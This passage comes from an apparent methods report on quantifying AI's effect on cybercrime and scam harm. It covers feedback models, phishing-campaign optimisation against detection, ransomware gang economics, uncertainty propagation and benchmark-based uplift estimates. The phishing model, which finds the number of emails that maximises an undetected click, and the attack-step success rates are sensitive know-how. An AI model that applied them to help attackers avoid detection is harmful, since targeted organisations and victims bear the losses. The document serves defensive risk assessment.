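A small model shows how entry and defence interact. Let H be yearly harm divided by baseline harm, so that H is 1 without AI. Let u be the technical uplift, the ratio by which AI would raise the success rate if defenders did nothing, and let s be the ratio that remains after they react. The model assumes that

**volume relative to baseline = s^e**

**s = u × H^(−d)**

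The exponent e is the strength of entry. If e is 1, an attack that succeeds twice as often draws twice as many attempts, and if e is 0, volume stays the same. The exponent d is the strength of defence. If d is 1, when harm doubles, defenders halve the success rate attackers would otherwise have.

With a fixed loss per victim, H is the volume ratio multiplied by s, or s^(1 + e). Replacing s with u × H^(−d) and collecting the powers of H gives

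**H = u^((1 + e) ÷ (1 + d(1 + e)))**

The table applies this to the invented scam, with a technical uplift of 2.

| Entry (e) | Defence (d) | Success ratio | Volume ratio | H | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | $200 million |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $400 million |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | $141 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.59 | $159 million |

These exponents are illustrative and have not been measured, but they show that the same message test result could mean an extra $41 million or $300 million a year in losses, depending on how people respond.

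Entry matters much less when defenders react strongly. It adds $200 million if d is 0 but only $18 million if d is 1, because each new operator leads defenders to respond in ways that make the scam less profitable for all operators. H cannot exceed u^(1/d), however large e becomes. That limit is $200 million when d is 1 and $1.6 billion when d is 0.25.

In this model, harm never falls below the baseline because defenders react only to additional harm. If AI gives defenders better tools from the start, u should be the attackers' uplift divided by the defenders' uplift. For example, if AI doubles the success rate of scam messages but improved filters halve it, harm stays the same. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, but say that nobody has the data to confirm it yet.

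AI also tripled the number of contacts in the invented scam. If operators respond to their yearly earnings, the combined uplift of 6 replaces u. With both exponents at 1, harm then rises to about $330 million instead of the $600 million that the simple product gives.

### Estimating the exponents

To estimate e, an assessor needs an event that changed how well an attack worked, and a count of attempts before and after it:

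**e = ln(volume ratio) ÷ ln(success ratio)**

If a new filter cut the success rate by 20% and operators then made 10% fewer attempts, e would be about 0.47. If a doubled success rate brought in 20% more operators, e would be about 0.26.

Estimating d requires keeping the technique the same while losses change. Researchers could send the same kind of test email each year to similar people behind ordinary filters. If losses doubled and the emails then worked 30% less often, d would be about 0.5. The success rate would also fall as attackers ran out of new victims, so this estimate would include some of that effect.

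Ordinary crime statistics are a poor way to measure how attackers and defenders react to each other. Success affects harm and harm affects success, so plotting one against the other mixes the two reactions. An outside event that affects only one side, such as a new law for banks or a fall in the price of a tool that only criminals use, would help separate them. Most fraud data also count victims but leave out failed attempts, so a fall in victims could mean fewer attempts or a lower success rate.

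Both exponents also depend on the period. The forum evidence suggests that AI had brought in few newcomers by mid-2026, which points to a low e among small-time criminals over a few years. The forums provide little evidence about scam compounds, whose managers can recruit or traffic more workers when profits rise.

### When one alert stops a whole campaign

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, model a phishing campaign against a single organisation. The attacker wants at least one employee to click before anybody raises the alarm, and one alert is enough to expose every email in the campaign. If the attacker sends N emails, each with a probability p of a click and a probability a of an alert, then

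**P(click and no alert) = (1 − (1 − p)^N) × (1 − a)^N**

More emails make a click likelier but also make an alert likelier, so there is a best number to send.

| Case | Click rate | Emails caught by software | Best number of emails | Chance of an undetected click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic emails written by people | 3% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| Tailored emails written by AI | 30% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
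| The same, against better software | 30% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

Employees also report some emails. Lohn and Jackson list the reporting rate as 1.5% in the first two cases and 0.5% in the last, but their formula gives an 84% chance of success in the second case only if the rate there is 0.5%. At 1.5%, the attacker should send eight emails and would succeed 77% of the time.

In this example, AI multiplies the click rate by ten but the campaign's success rate by only three, and software that catches a quarter of the emails cancels the gain. Lohn and Jackson conclude that organisations which attackers already target heavily may notice little change, since a person could write so few emails by hand. They worry more about organisations that attackers used to consider too obscure to be worth a tailored message.

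Total harm could therefore rise even if the better software works as hoped. An operator who can send 2,600 emails a year could target 100 organisations with 26 generic emails each, and would get an undetected click in 28 of them. The same operator could instead target 1,300 organisations with two AI-written emails each, and would get an undetected click in 364. Sharing alerts would reduce that number, because a warning from one organisation could protect the rest. People at home get this protection only if an email provider or bank passes on what it learns from other customers.

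### Whether larger efforts favour attack or defence

The feedback model keeps d constant, but the advantage may shift as both sides do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with a model of zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. Then

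**expected zero days = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a system that has ten, the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if both find all ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, after which they help the defender.

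Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains from gaps in the defender's coverage. At high effort, the defender has closed nearly all of those gaps. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to fill the whole front.

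In this model, nobody adds new flaws and the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. But real software may still be far from the halfway point. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 20, the attacker keeps 19.6 of its 20 on average, so the defender's search barely helps.

Lohn and Jackson are less confident that defenders will eventually find most flaws. In their model, the rate of discovery falls with time t in proportion to t^(−k). They set k to 3 for fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes. Of the flaws that fuzzing will find after the first month, it finds 75% by the end of the second month and 99% by the end of the tenth. Developers who speed up fuzzing can fix most of those flaws before release.

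For groups of human researchers, k is about 0.4, and they keep finding flaws. Counting again from the end of the first month, a 100-month search finds about five times as many flaws as a ten-month one. Speeding up that kind of search could give attackers new flaws long after people start using the software. Lohn and Jackson therefore think that faster tools help defenders, while more inventive ones might do more harm than good.

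The two papers disagree mainly about whether there are few enough flaws to find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run if their tools find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Lohn and Jackson wrote when automated tools were much less inventive than people, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a test network with no planted way in. This suggests that the human figure may now be the better guide to AI.

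### Slow defences

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch. Lohn and Jackson report that about 80% of flaws have a patch on the day they become public, but after 100 days only about half of machines have patches installed for half of the flaws. Writing patches instantly would lower the peak share of exposed computers by about 13%, while installing them five times faster would lower it by about 25%.

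Equal progress on both sides can therefore help attackers. If AI wrote both patches and attack code instantly while installation stayed slow, about 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those tools. Lohn has since argued, in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), that adaptive, large-scale attackers can also break down defence in depth, the practice of relying on several imperfect layers of protection. In the feedback model, that would lower d.

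When defenders are slow to react, they allow extra harm that the final value of H leaves out. In the invented scam with no entry and d at 1, harm settles at $141 million a year. If defenders take two years to react, harm is $200 million in each of those years. The total increase above the baseline over five years is $324 million, compared with $207 million if they react at once. If new operators also arrive before the defences do, yearly harm could reach $400 million before falling to $159 million.

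Rules take longer to change than filters do. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) consulted on bank-transfer scams in 2021, settled its rule on refunding victims in December 2023 and brought it into force in October 2024. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the PSR planned to consult formally on changes to the rule in December 2026.

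### What a refund rule did to scams

Britain's rule on bank-transfer scams splits the cost of each refund equally between the sending and receiving firms, which gave receiving firms a new reason to look for criminals among their own customers. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compares the rule's first year with the last nine months of 2023.

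After seasonal adjustment, the value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell by only 12%, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, so the average payment shrank too. This may be partly because scammers asked for several small payments instead of one large one. Nobody counted the failed attempts, so we cannot tell how much of the fall came from volume and how much from the success rate.

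The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no control group, so Frontier Economics compares firms with each other instead. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. This fits the explanation that firms with more to lose did more. But firms that have an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards even if the rules don't change, so part of the pattern could be chance.

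The comparison also assumes that scams would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. If AI would have increased them, as Frontier Economics thinks likely, the rule prevented more than £73 million in losses. The comparison covers only scams that victims reported within six months, but investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light. This delay helps explain why UK Finance, which dates scams by when firms close the claims, reports rising losses in 2025.

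The evaluation's one figure on AI detection comes from a payment firm that added machine-learning models, held risky payments, improved its warnings and watched incoming money more closely. The firm's losses were about 50% below its own forecast, even though payments grew. This difference does not measure the effect of AI detection, because the models were only one part of the programme and the forecast may have been too high.

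The evaluation published in July is fairly strong evidence that the rule has reduced fraud in the payments it covers, although Silvija Krupena of the company RedCompass Labs had told Payment Expert (2026) in February 2026 that it "has not reduced fraud itself". The decline may have levelled off. PSR (2026) data show about 58,400 reimbursable claims closed in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025.

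### Scams that move elsewhere

Losses to scams that used foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scammers switching to these accounts could have offset anywhere from none to 53% of the £73 million reduction, depending on how much of the £39 million increase the rule caused. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that scammers were shifting at least some of their activity, but the amount cannot be determined from the data.

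Scams that send money to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. This growth is weaker evidence of displacement, because these scams had been growing steadily since early 2023. The 21% figure already includes many of them, so subtracting their growth from the £73 million would count it twice.

Card fraud moved in a similar way after Britain introduced cards with chips and PINs. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reports that criminals copied the cards' magnetic strips and used the copies in cash machines. As British machines stopped accepting those strips, the criminals withdrew money abroad. Fraudulent overseas transactions on British cards reached £93.9 million by 2010.

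Because of displacement, a test at one bank can overstate a defence's effect on total harm. If a bank's new filter prevents $10 million in losses, but the scammers then take an extra $6 million from customers of other banks, the filter has reduced total harm by $4 million. In the British data, the rate of outgoing scam payments rose after the rule at some firms where it had been low, by as much as 64%. Scammers driven away from other firms may have moved to these, although chance can also produce large percentage changes when the starting rate is low.

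AI could make it easier for attackers to switch to victims in other countries. Scam workers already use it to write in languages they do not speak, so better defences in one country may lead them to target another. An estimate that covers only the first country would then show a fall in harm but leave out the new losses in the second.

### Paying for the defence

Anderson and colleagues count defence as part of what cybercrime costs society, and it can cost far more than the criminals earn. In their most extreme case, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. According to MIT Technology Review, another such network, Grum, earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost 20% of all spam, when spam cost the world about $20 billion a year in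 filtering, storage and other expenses.

An estimate based on spammers' earnings, or even their customers' losses, would miss nearly all of this cost. Defence spending is a smaller share of the total for cybercrime as a whole. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate it at about $100 billion a year, compared with $400 billion for direct losses and response costs.

Anderson and colleagues argue that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals, because a few gangs can be responsible for many attacks. CircleID's *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) objects that losses may be small because people spend so much on prevention, just as a small dental bill may result from regular brushing. For this reason, it is better to compare a defence's cost with the losses it prevents than with the losses that remain. The prevented losses depend on what attackers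 would have done without the defence.

The British rule is one of the few cases with figures for both the cost to firms and the reduction in scams. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in scams leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation excludes refunds. If it also adds a likely £18 million reduction in scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts the full £39 million increase in foreign transfers, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million.

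These figures leave out the time that honest customers lose to delayed and blocked payments. The PSR had expected such friction to cost £6 million to £25 million a year, which would make the final range negative or nearly so. Frontier Economics still judges the rule worthwhile because it expects that scams would otherwise have grown. It also gives no monetary value to the distress the rule spares people.

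An estimate of AI's harm should include what defenders spend in response. In the invented scam with no entry and d at 1, defence holds the increase in losses to $41 million a year instead of $100 million. If banks spend an extra $50 million a year to achieve that, the total cost of AI assistance is $91 million a year. The defence is still worth paying for, but it saves society only $9 million a year.

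## How uncertainty in each term adds up

An assessor may not know exactly how many scammers there are, how many people they contact or how much each victim loses, but can still give a range for each. These ranges combine into a range for the total harm that is wider than any of them.

### Adding ranges on a logarithmic scale

These terms are usually uncertain by a multiplicative factor. For example, the true number of operators might be a fifth of the best estimate or five times as large. The lognormal distribution suits such quantities. It assumes that the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the true value is as likely to be less than a third of the median as more than three times the median.

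Let R be the 95th percentile of a term divided by its 5th percentile. On a logarithmic scale, these percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations below and above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

**σ = ln(R) ÷ 3.29**

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add:

**σ² of the total = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²**

The table applies this to the invented scam, whose median yearly harm is $100 million. The R values are assumptions. A fifth factor, with a median of 1, allows for how attackers and defenders react.

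| Term | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | R | Share of variance | R of the total if this term were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 0.07–0.14% | 2 | 2% | 129 |
| Attempts per operator | 10,000 | 3,200–32,000 | 10 | 22% | 76 |
| Operators | 2,000 | 370–11,000 | 30 | 48% | 34 |
| Loss per victim | $5,000 | $1,700–$15,000 | 9 | 20% | 81 |
| Reactions | 1 | 0.5–2 | 4 | 8% | 111 |
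| Total harm | $100 million | $9 million–$1.2 billion | 136 | 100% | – |

The range for loss per victim describes uncertainty about the average loss, not the differences between one victim and another.

The 90% range for total harm is much narrower than the $680,000 to $14.7 billion you would get by multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends, because the chance that all five terms exceed their 95th percentiles is about one in 3 million. Some terms will probably be higher than expected and others lower, so the errors partly cancel.

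The term with the widest range has a disproportionate effect on the total's uncertainty, because the formula squares each σ. A perfect measurement of the success rate would reduce the total's R, the ratio of the top of its range to the bottom, only from 136 to 129. A perfect count of operators would reduce it to 34, which is still a wide range.

Better tests of success sometimes help more. GPT-5.5 completed a cyber range in two of ten runs, which gives an R of about 14 for its success rate on that range. If the success rate's R were 14 instead of 2, the total's R would be about 250 and the success rate would account for 23% of the variance. More runs would help at first, but the benefit would shrink as the other terms made up a growing share of the variance.

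### Best guesses, medians and means

The median of the scam's total is $100 million, but the mean is about $304 million. For a lognormal quantity,

**mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)**

The mean is higher than the median because total harm can exceed the median by far more than it can fall below it. The true total has a 77% chance of being below the mean. The highest 5% of possible totals contribute 44% of the mean, and the highest 1% contribute about 20%. An assessor who has thought carefully about the 5th and 95th percentiles may still have no evidence about the highest 1%, so the mean depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

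Aggregate expected harm is the mean, which is the right figure for comparing expected costs and benefits. A report that gives only the mean or only the median should state which it is.

Multiplying "best guesses" can give a total lower than both the median and the mean. Murray and colleagues, in their study of nine cyberattacks, cite evidence that experts tend to report the most likely value, or mode, and warn against multiplying modes. In the invented scam, the modes of the five terms multiply to $11 million. The true total has a 93% chance of being higher, and its mean is 28 times as high.

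Multiplying the means of independent terms gives the correct mean, but it can hide how likely a very low total is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with a toy example about the chance of intelligent life in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of life at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

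Setting all nine factors to 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in the galaxy. At that rate, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random instead, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The mean was still 100 civilisations, but the median was about nine.

Because the mean depends on the width of a range, a change in width can look like a change in risk. Suppose an assessor keeps the median number of operators at 2,000 but gives the AI-assisted case an R of 5 instead of 30. The mean number of operators then falls by about a third, from 3,400 to 2,250, although nothing suggests that AI reduces the number of operators.

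When Murray and colleagues used language models in place of human experts, their estimates showed less risk with AI than without it for state-backed espionage and for ransomware against large companies. They attribute this partly to the language models giving narrower, more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. The lower risk also reflects the models' predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

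### When terms move together

The calculation so far assumes that errors in different terms are unrelated. But if scamming has become easier than the assessor thinks, both the number of operators and the attempts each one makes may be higher than estimated. With a correlation ρ between the logarithms of two terms, the variance of the total gains an extra piece:

**extra variance = 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂**

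A correlation of 0.5 between operators and attempts raises the total's R from 136 to about 285. The total's range becomes $6 million to $1.7 billion and its mean rises to $437 million, although its median and the range of each term stay the same.

The correlation can also be negative because of how the assessor obtained the numbers. If the assessor knows roughly how many messages scammers send in total but not how many people share the work, a higher estimate of the number of operators implies fewer attempts by each. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the total's R to about 56.

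Many models leave out these links. Anterola and colleagues ignore correlation between the stages of an attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that some models in the style of FAIR, the security industry's standard, treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

One remedy is to model the shared cause. If attackers' skill affects several steps of an intrusion, the model first draws a level of skill and then sets each step's success rate accordingly. A Bayesian network represents a set of such dependencies as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes these networks for AI-assisted phishing, partly because analysts can update them as new evidence arrives. If nobody can identify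 the cause, a copula can link two terms without changing the range of either. The assessor still has to choose the strength of the link, usually with little data.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula for adding variances works only if every term is lognormal and the terms simply multiply. Real models contain success rates that cannot exceed 100%, victim pools that run out and limits on the number of accounts a scammer can open. Analysts therefore usually turn to Monte Carlo simulation, which needs no special formula:

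1. Draw one value at random from the distribution of each term.
2. Calculate the total harm from those values.
3. Repeat many thousands of times and sort the totals.

One draw for the invented scam might have 900 operators, 22,000 attempts each, a success rate of 0.12%, a loss of $3,100 per victim and a reaction factor of 0.8, for a total of about $59 million. After 10,000 draws, the 500th-lowest total estimates the 5th percentile and the 500th-highest estimates the 95th.

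With 10,000 draws, the calculated mean has a standard error of about $9 million, or 3%. More draws would shrink this error but not narrow the range of $9 million to $1.2 billion, because the range reflects what the assessor doesn't know about scammers.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's best guess and range. They use beta distributions for probabilities, which keep every draw between 0 and 1, and a related type called PERT for quantities such as the number of attackers. In each round, they draw every term from the same expert, because an expert's answers may be linked.

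Suppose one expert estimates 1,000 operators making 5,000 attempts each per year, and another estimates 10,000 operators making 50,000 each. Their yearly totals are 5 million and 500 million attempts, with a mean of 252.5 million. If a simulation paired one expert's operator count with the other's attempts per operator in half of its draws, the mean would fall to about 151 million, and half of the totals would be 50 million, which neither expert believes.

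Murray and colleagues simulate uncertainty about the average yearly harm but not chance variation from year to year. This variation hardly matters for a scam with thousands of similar losses, but it determines the year's total for an attack that succeeds once a decade. A two-level simulation would include it by first drawing a value for each term and then simulating a year with those values. They leave this out to keep the model simple. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

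### Which term matters most

Variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol' indices, measure how much of the variance in the result comes from each term. To find the first-order index for operators, an analyst fixes their number at one value, averages the result over the other terms, and repeats this for every possible number of operators. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. When the result is the logarithm of harm, these indices equal the shares in the table, including 48% for operators and 2% for the success rate.

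When harm is measured in dollars, the first-order index for operators is only 23%, and the five first-order indices add up to 40%. The other 60% of the variance comes from interactions between terms. For example, an extra 1,000 operators do much more harm if each makes 30,000 attempts than if each makes 3,000. A term's total index adds its interactions to its first-order index, and is 74% for operators and 5% for the success rate. Total indices can add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every term involved.

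Borgonovo's delta uses the whole distribution instead of its variance. For each possible value x of a term, an analyst compares the distribution of harm when the term equals x with the distribution when it is uncertain:

**delta = ½ × average over x of the area between the two distributions**

A delta of 0 means that the assessor would learn nothing about the total from learning the term's value. In the invented scam, delta is about 0.30 for operators and 0.04 for the success rate.

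Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that taking the logarithm of the result leaves delta unchanged but can change Sobol' indices substantially. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that Sobol' indices are unaffected only by shifting or rescaling the result, such as converting dollars to pounds. An assessor who reports that operators account for "48% of the uncertainty" should therefore add that this refers to the logarithm of harm. Delta also works when terms are correlated, while standard Sobol' indices require independent terms.

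Murray and colleagues use delta for the nine cyberattacks they study, where no single term dominated. The pattern differs for the invented scam because its assumed ranges are so unequal.

### What a better measurement is worth

A term can contribute much of the uncertainty without being worth studying. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial for public health researchers, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) measure the benefit of new information by how much it is expected to improve a decision or an estimate. When someone has to choose between policies, information that cannot change the choice has no value.

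Suppose a government can halve the scam's harm with a programme that costs $120 million a year. Half of the mean harm is $152 million, so the programme has an expected net benefit of $32 million and the government should fund it. But it pays for itself only if the scam does more than $240 million of harm a year, and the chance of that is 28%. Better information could save the government from funding a programme that costs more than the harm it prevents.

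| What the government learns before deciding | Expected value per year |
|---|---|
| Every term exactly | $59 million |
| The number of operators exactly | $39 million |
| The number of operators, with R reduced from 30 to 10 | $26 million |
| The success rate exactly | $1.8 million |

The top row is the expected value of perfect information. If the government knew the true harm, it would fund the programme only when its benefits exceeded its costs, for an expected net benefit of $91 million instead of $32 million. *Value of Information* (2017) describes the expected value of perfect information as an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. The second and fourth rows give the value of learning one term perfectly. The third gives the value of an imperfect study, which is worth doing if it costs less than the expected improvement in the decision.

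If the programme cost only $20 million a year, perfect knowledge of every term would be worth less than $3 million. The harm would be just as uncertain, but funding the programme would be the right choice across most of the range of harm estimates.

When the aim is only to estimate harm, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues measure the value of information by the expected reduction in variance, which gives the same ranking as the first-order Sobol' indices. This ranking doesn't account for how feasible each quantity is to measure. Knowing the exact number of operators would reduce the expected variance over 20 times as much as knowing the exact success rate, but nobody knows how to count operators, whereas researchers can run another message test next month to measure the success rate.

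### What cancels in a ratio

An assessor may only need to know how many times larger AI makes the harm. This ratio is the AI-assisted total divided by the baseline total, and the baseline terms cancel because they appear in both. For example, the ratio is the same whether 2,000 or 20,000 operators run the scam, as long as the number is the same with and without AI.

Suppose AI doubles the success rate (R of 3) and triples the attempts per operator (R of 4). Reactions again have an R of 4 but now affect only the AI-assisted case. The ratio of AI-assisted harm to baseline harm then has a median of 6 and an R of about 9, or a range of roughly 2 to 18. The AI-assisted harm in dollars has an R of about 185, because it still depends on all the baseline terms.

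This works in a simulation only if each draw uses the same baseline values with and without AI. An assessor who drew them separately would sometimes compare 11,000 operators with AI to 370 without it. The ratio's R would then be about 1,100, almost entirely because of this mistake.

The number of operators cancels out of the ratio only if AI doesn't change it. If AI might draw in new operators or let gangs manage with fewer, the ratio must include a term for that change. Giving that term an R of 3 would raise the ratio's R from about 9 to 12. Estimating the dollar increase caused by AI still requires the full baseline.

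Absolute numbers can affect even the ratio. In the earlier example with a few highly susceptible people, the uplift was about 2 when operators shared a pool of one million people and about 5 when they shared 20 million. More operators exhaust the pool sooner, so the number of operators no longer cancels out of the ratio. Absolute numbers also matter when a total covers several attack types. If AI multiplies one type's harm by 6 and another's by 1.2, the overall ratio is 3.6 if each causes half of the baseline harm, but about 1.7 if the first causes only a tenth.

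### When the formula is wrong

Simulating a formula with varied inputs doesn't account for errors in the formula itself. If the formula doesn't limit the number of potential victims, every draw omits that limit, and the resulting range can be narrow and far too high.

In the case with a few highly susceptible people, the simple product gave an AI-caused increase of $500 million a year, while a model that allowed for exhaustion gave $55 million. If each model has an R of 10, giving them equal weight produces a combined range of about $22 million to $1.2 billion, with an R of about 55. An assessor who ran only one model would report an R of 10 and have no sign that it left out the uncertainty about which model to use.

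Omissions can also make an estimate too low. Murray and colleagues mention "leak" terms, which account for routes to a successful attack that are missing from a model, but set them to zero for simplicity. In the earlier intrusion example, phishing or a software flaw gave the attacker a 28% chance of getting in. An independent 5% chance of getting in by some other route would raise that to about 32%, and drawing more samples from a model of only the original two routes would not reveal the difference.

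Comparing several models helps only if they differ in the part that is wrong. If all of them assume that scammers never change targets, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. The workshop report by Jackson, Raman and colleagues lists how to choose a structure, use multiple models and validate results among the field's open problems.

Comparing a model with outside data can reveal errors that simulation cannot. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistently collected yearly figures show no effect, Murray and colleagues would treat this as significant evidence against the model and review both its numbers and its choice of variables.

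## Models that build the estimate term by term

In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first attempts to estimate every term of the harm formula for real types of attack. Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattacks, first without AI and then with increasingly capable AI systems. They explained where each number comes from, and many are educated guesses.

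### Nine attacks, split into steps

| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to divert a company's invoice payments |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought login details; stealing login details to sell |
| Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic until it fails; ransomware against smaller firms; ransomware against large firms |
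| Highly capable, usually state-backed group | Cutting off power at a regional electricity company; doing the same at a much larger one |
| Top hacking unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

The team picked nine attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Even if AI increases harm in most of them, it may add little harm in most other cyberattacks.

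Each model uses the four terms of the harm formula. For the success rate, the models use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The success rate is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each included tactic, given success at the one before.

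Giving each tactic a single probability keeps the number of estimates manageable, but each estimate can cover many steps. An intruder may have to move between computers many times, and an expert has to give one probability for all those moves together. The models also treat each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure, so they cannot represent a gang that encrypts only half of a firm's files.

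### Ransomware against smaller firms, without AI

The team's most detailed example is a ransomware affiliate, a gang that uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group and gives that group a share of the ransoms. The gang has about ten people and attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. It gets in through an unpatched flaw in internet-facing software, copies the victim's files, encrypts the originals and demands money.

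To count these gangs, the team starts with 700 affiliates worldwide, assuming that three large ransomware groups have 150 each and five smaller ones have 50 each. The team takes about 200 of the 700 to be ten-person gangs. It then assumes that 40% of these gangs attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

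The estimate ranges from 1 to 40 gangs. The team set three of the shares low together for the low end and high together for the high end, which exaggerates the range if the shares are independent. But it kept the number of affiliates fixed at 700 in both cases, although that number is also a guess, so the range could still be too narrow.

The team estimated attempts per gang in three ways:

- **Working time.** An attack takes about five person-days on average, including the failures. Six people could launch six attacks a week, but the team halved this because so many would be hard to manage. That gives about 150 a year.
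- **Past successes.** If each person succeeds three or four times a year and about 10% of attempts succeed, ten people make about 350 attempts.
- **Income.** A gang that wants one ransom a month needs about 400 attempts, if 10% of attacks succeed and 30% of victims pay.

It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

An assessor who estimates the number of attempts by dividing past successes by the success rate learns nothing new about the baseline, because multiplying those attempts by the same rate returns the original count of successes. With 35 successful attacks, a success rate of 10% implies 350 attempts and a rate of 5% implies 700, but the number of successful attacks is 35 in both cases. Separating attempts from the success rate is still useful for working out what AI would change.

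The estimate may also confuse attacks per person with attacks per gang. Two convicted members of the LockBit ransomware operation each carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year, which supports the per-person figure. But LockBit as a whole had about 2,500 victims in four years and 190 affiliates, or 3.3 victims a year per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. The final model assumes about 13 successful attacks a year per gang. Using 3.3 instead would lower baseline harm to about $27 million a year, roughly a quarter of the team's figure. The true rate may lie in between, since ten-person gangs probably attack more often than the average affiliate.

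The steps of the attack multiply to a success rate of 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim an average of $815,000: $650,000 for recovery and lost business, plus $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. With the loss rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

**10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

The model estimates 128 successful attacks. As a check, the team scaled up its ransom figure to all ransomware affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. However, this checks only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the harm in the model. The recovery costs come from a survey that asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack, which could make the average too high.

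### From test scores to attack steps

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues linked each uncertain term to one of two benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of about 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. The researchers linked BountyBench to the number of gangs, their attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench to the later steps and the losses. Some of these links are weak. For example, nothing in Cybench resembles negotiating a ransom.

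For each term, an estimator gives the value they would expect if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task and every easier one, but nothing harder. Real systems don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The best one on BountyBench had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking, where task 1 is the easiest. To convert this result into a single level of ability, the team added up those ranks, which gave 113, and looked for the largest sum below 113 that they could reach by counting up from task 1. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the total to 120. The team therefore treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved just two of those, along with three much harder tasks.

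The table shows the most likely values for the ransomware attack at two levels of AI. One corresponds to the best systems of late 2025, and the other to a system that can solve the hardest task the team used from each benchmark. The AI-assisted values come from language models that played the part of experts.

| Term or step | Without AI (5th–95th percentile) | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
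|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% | 82% |
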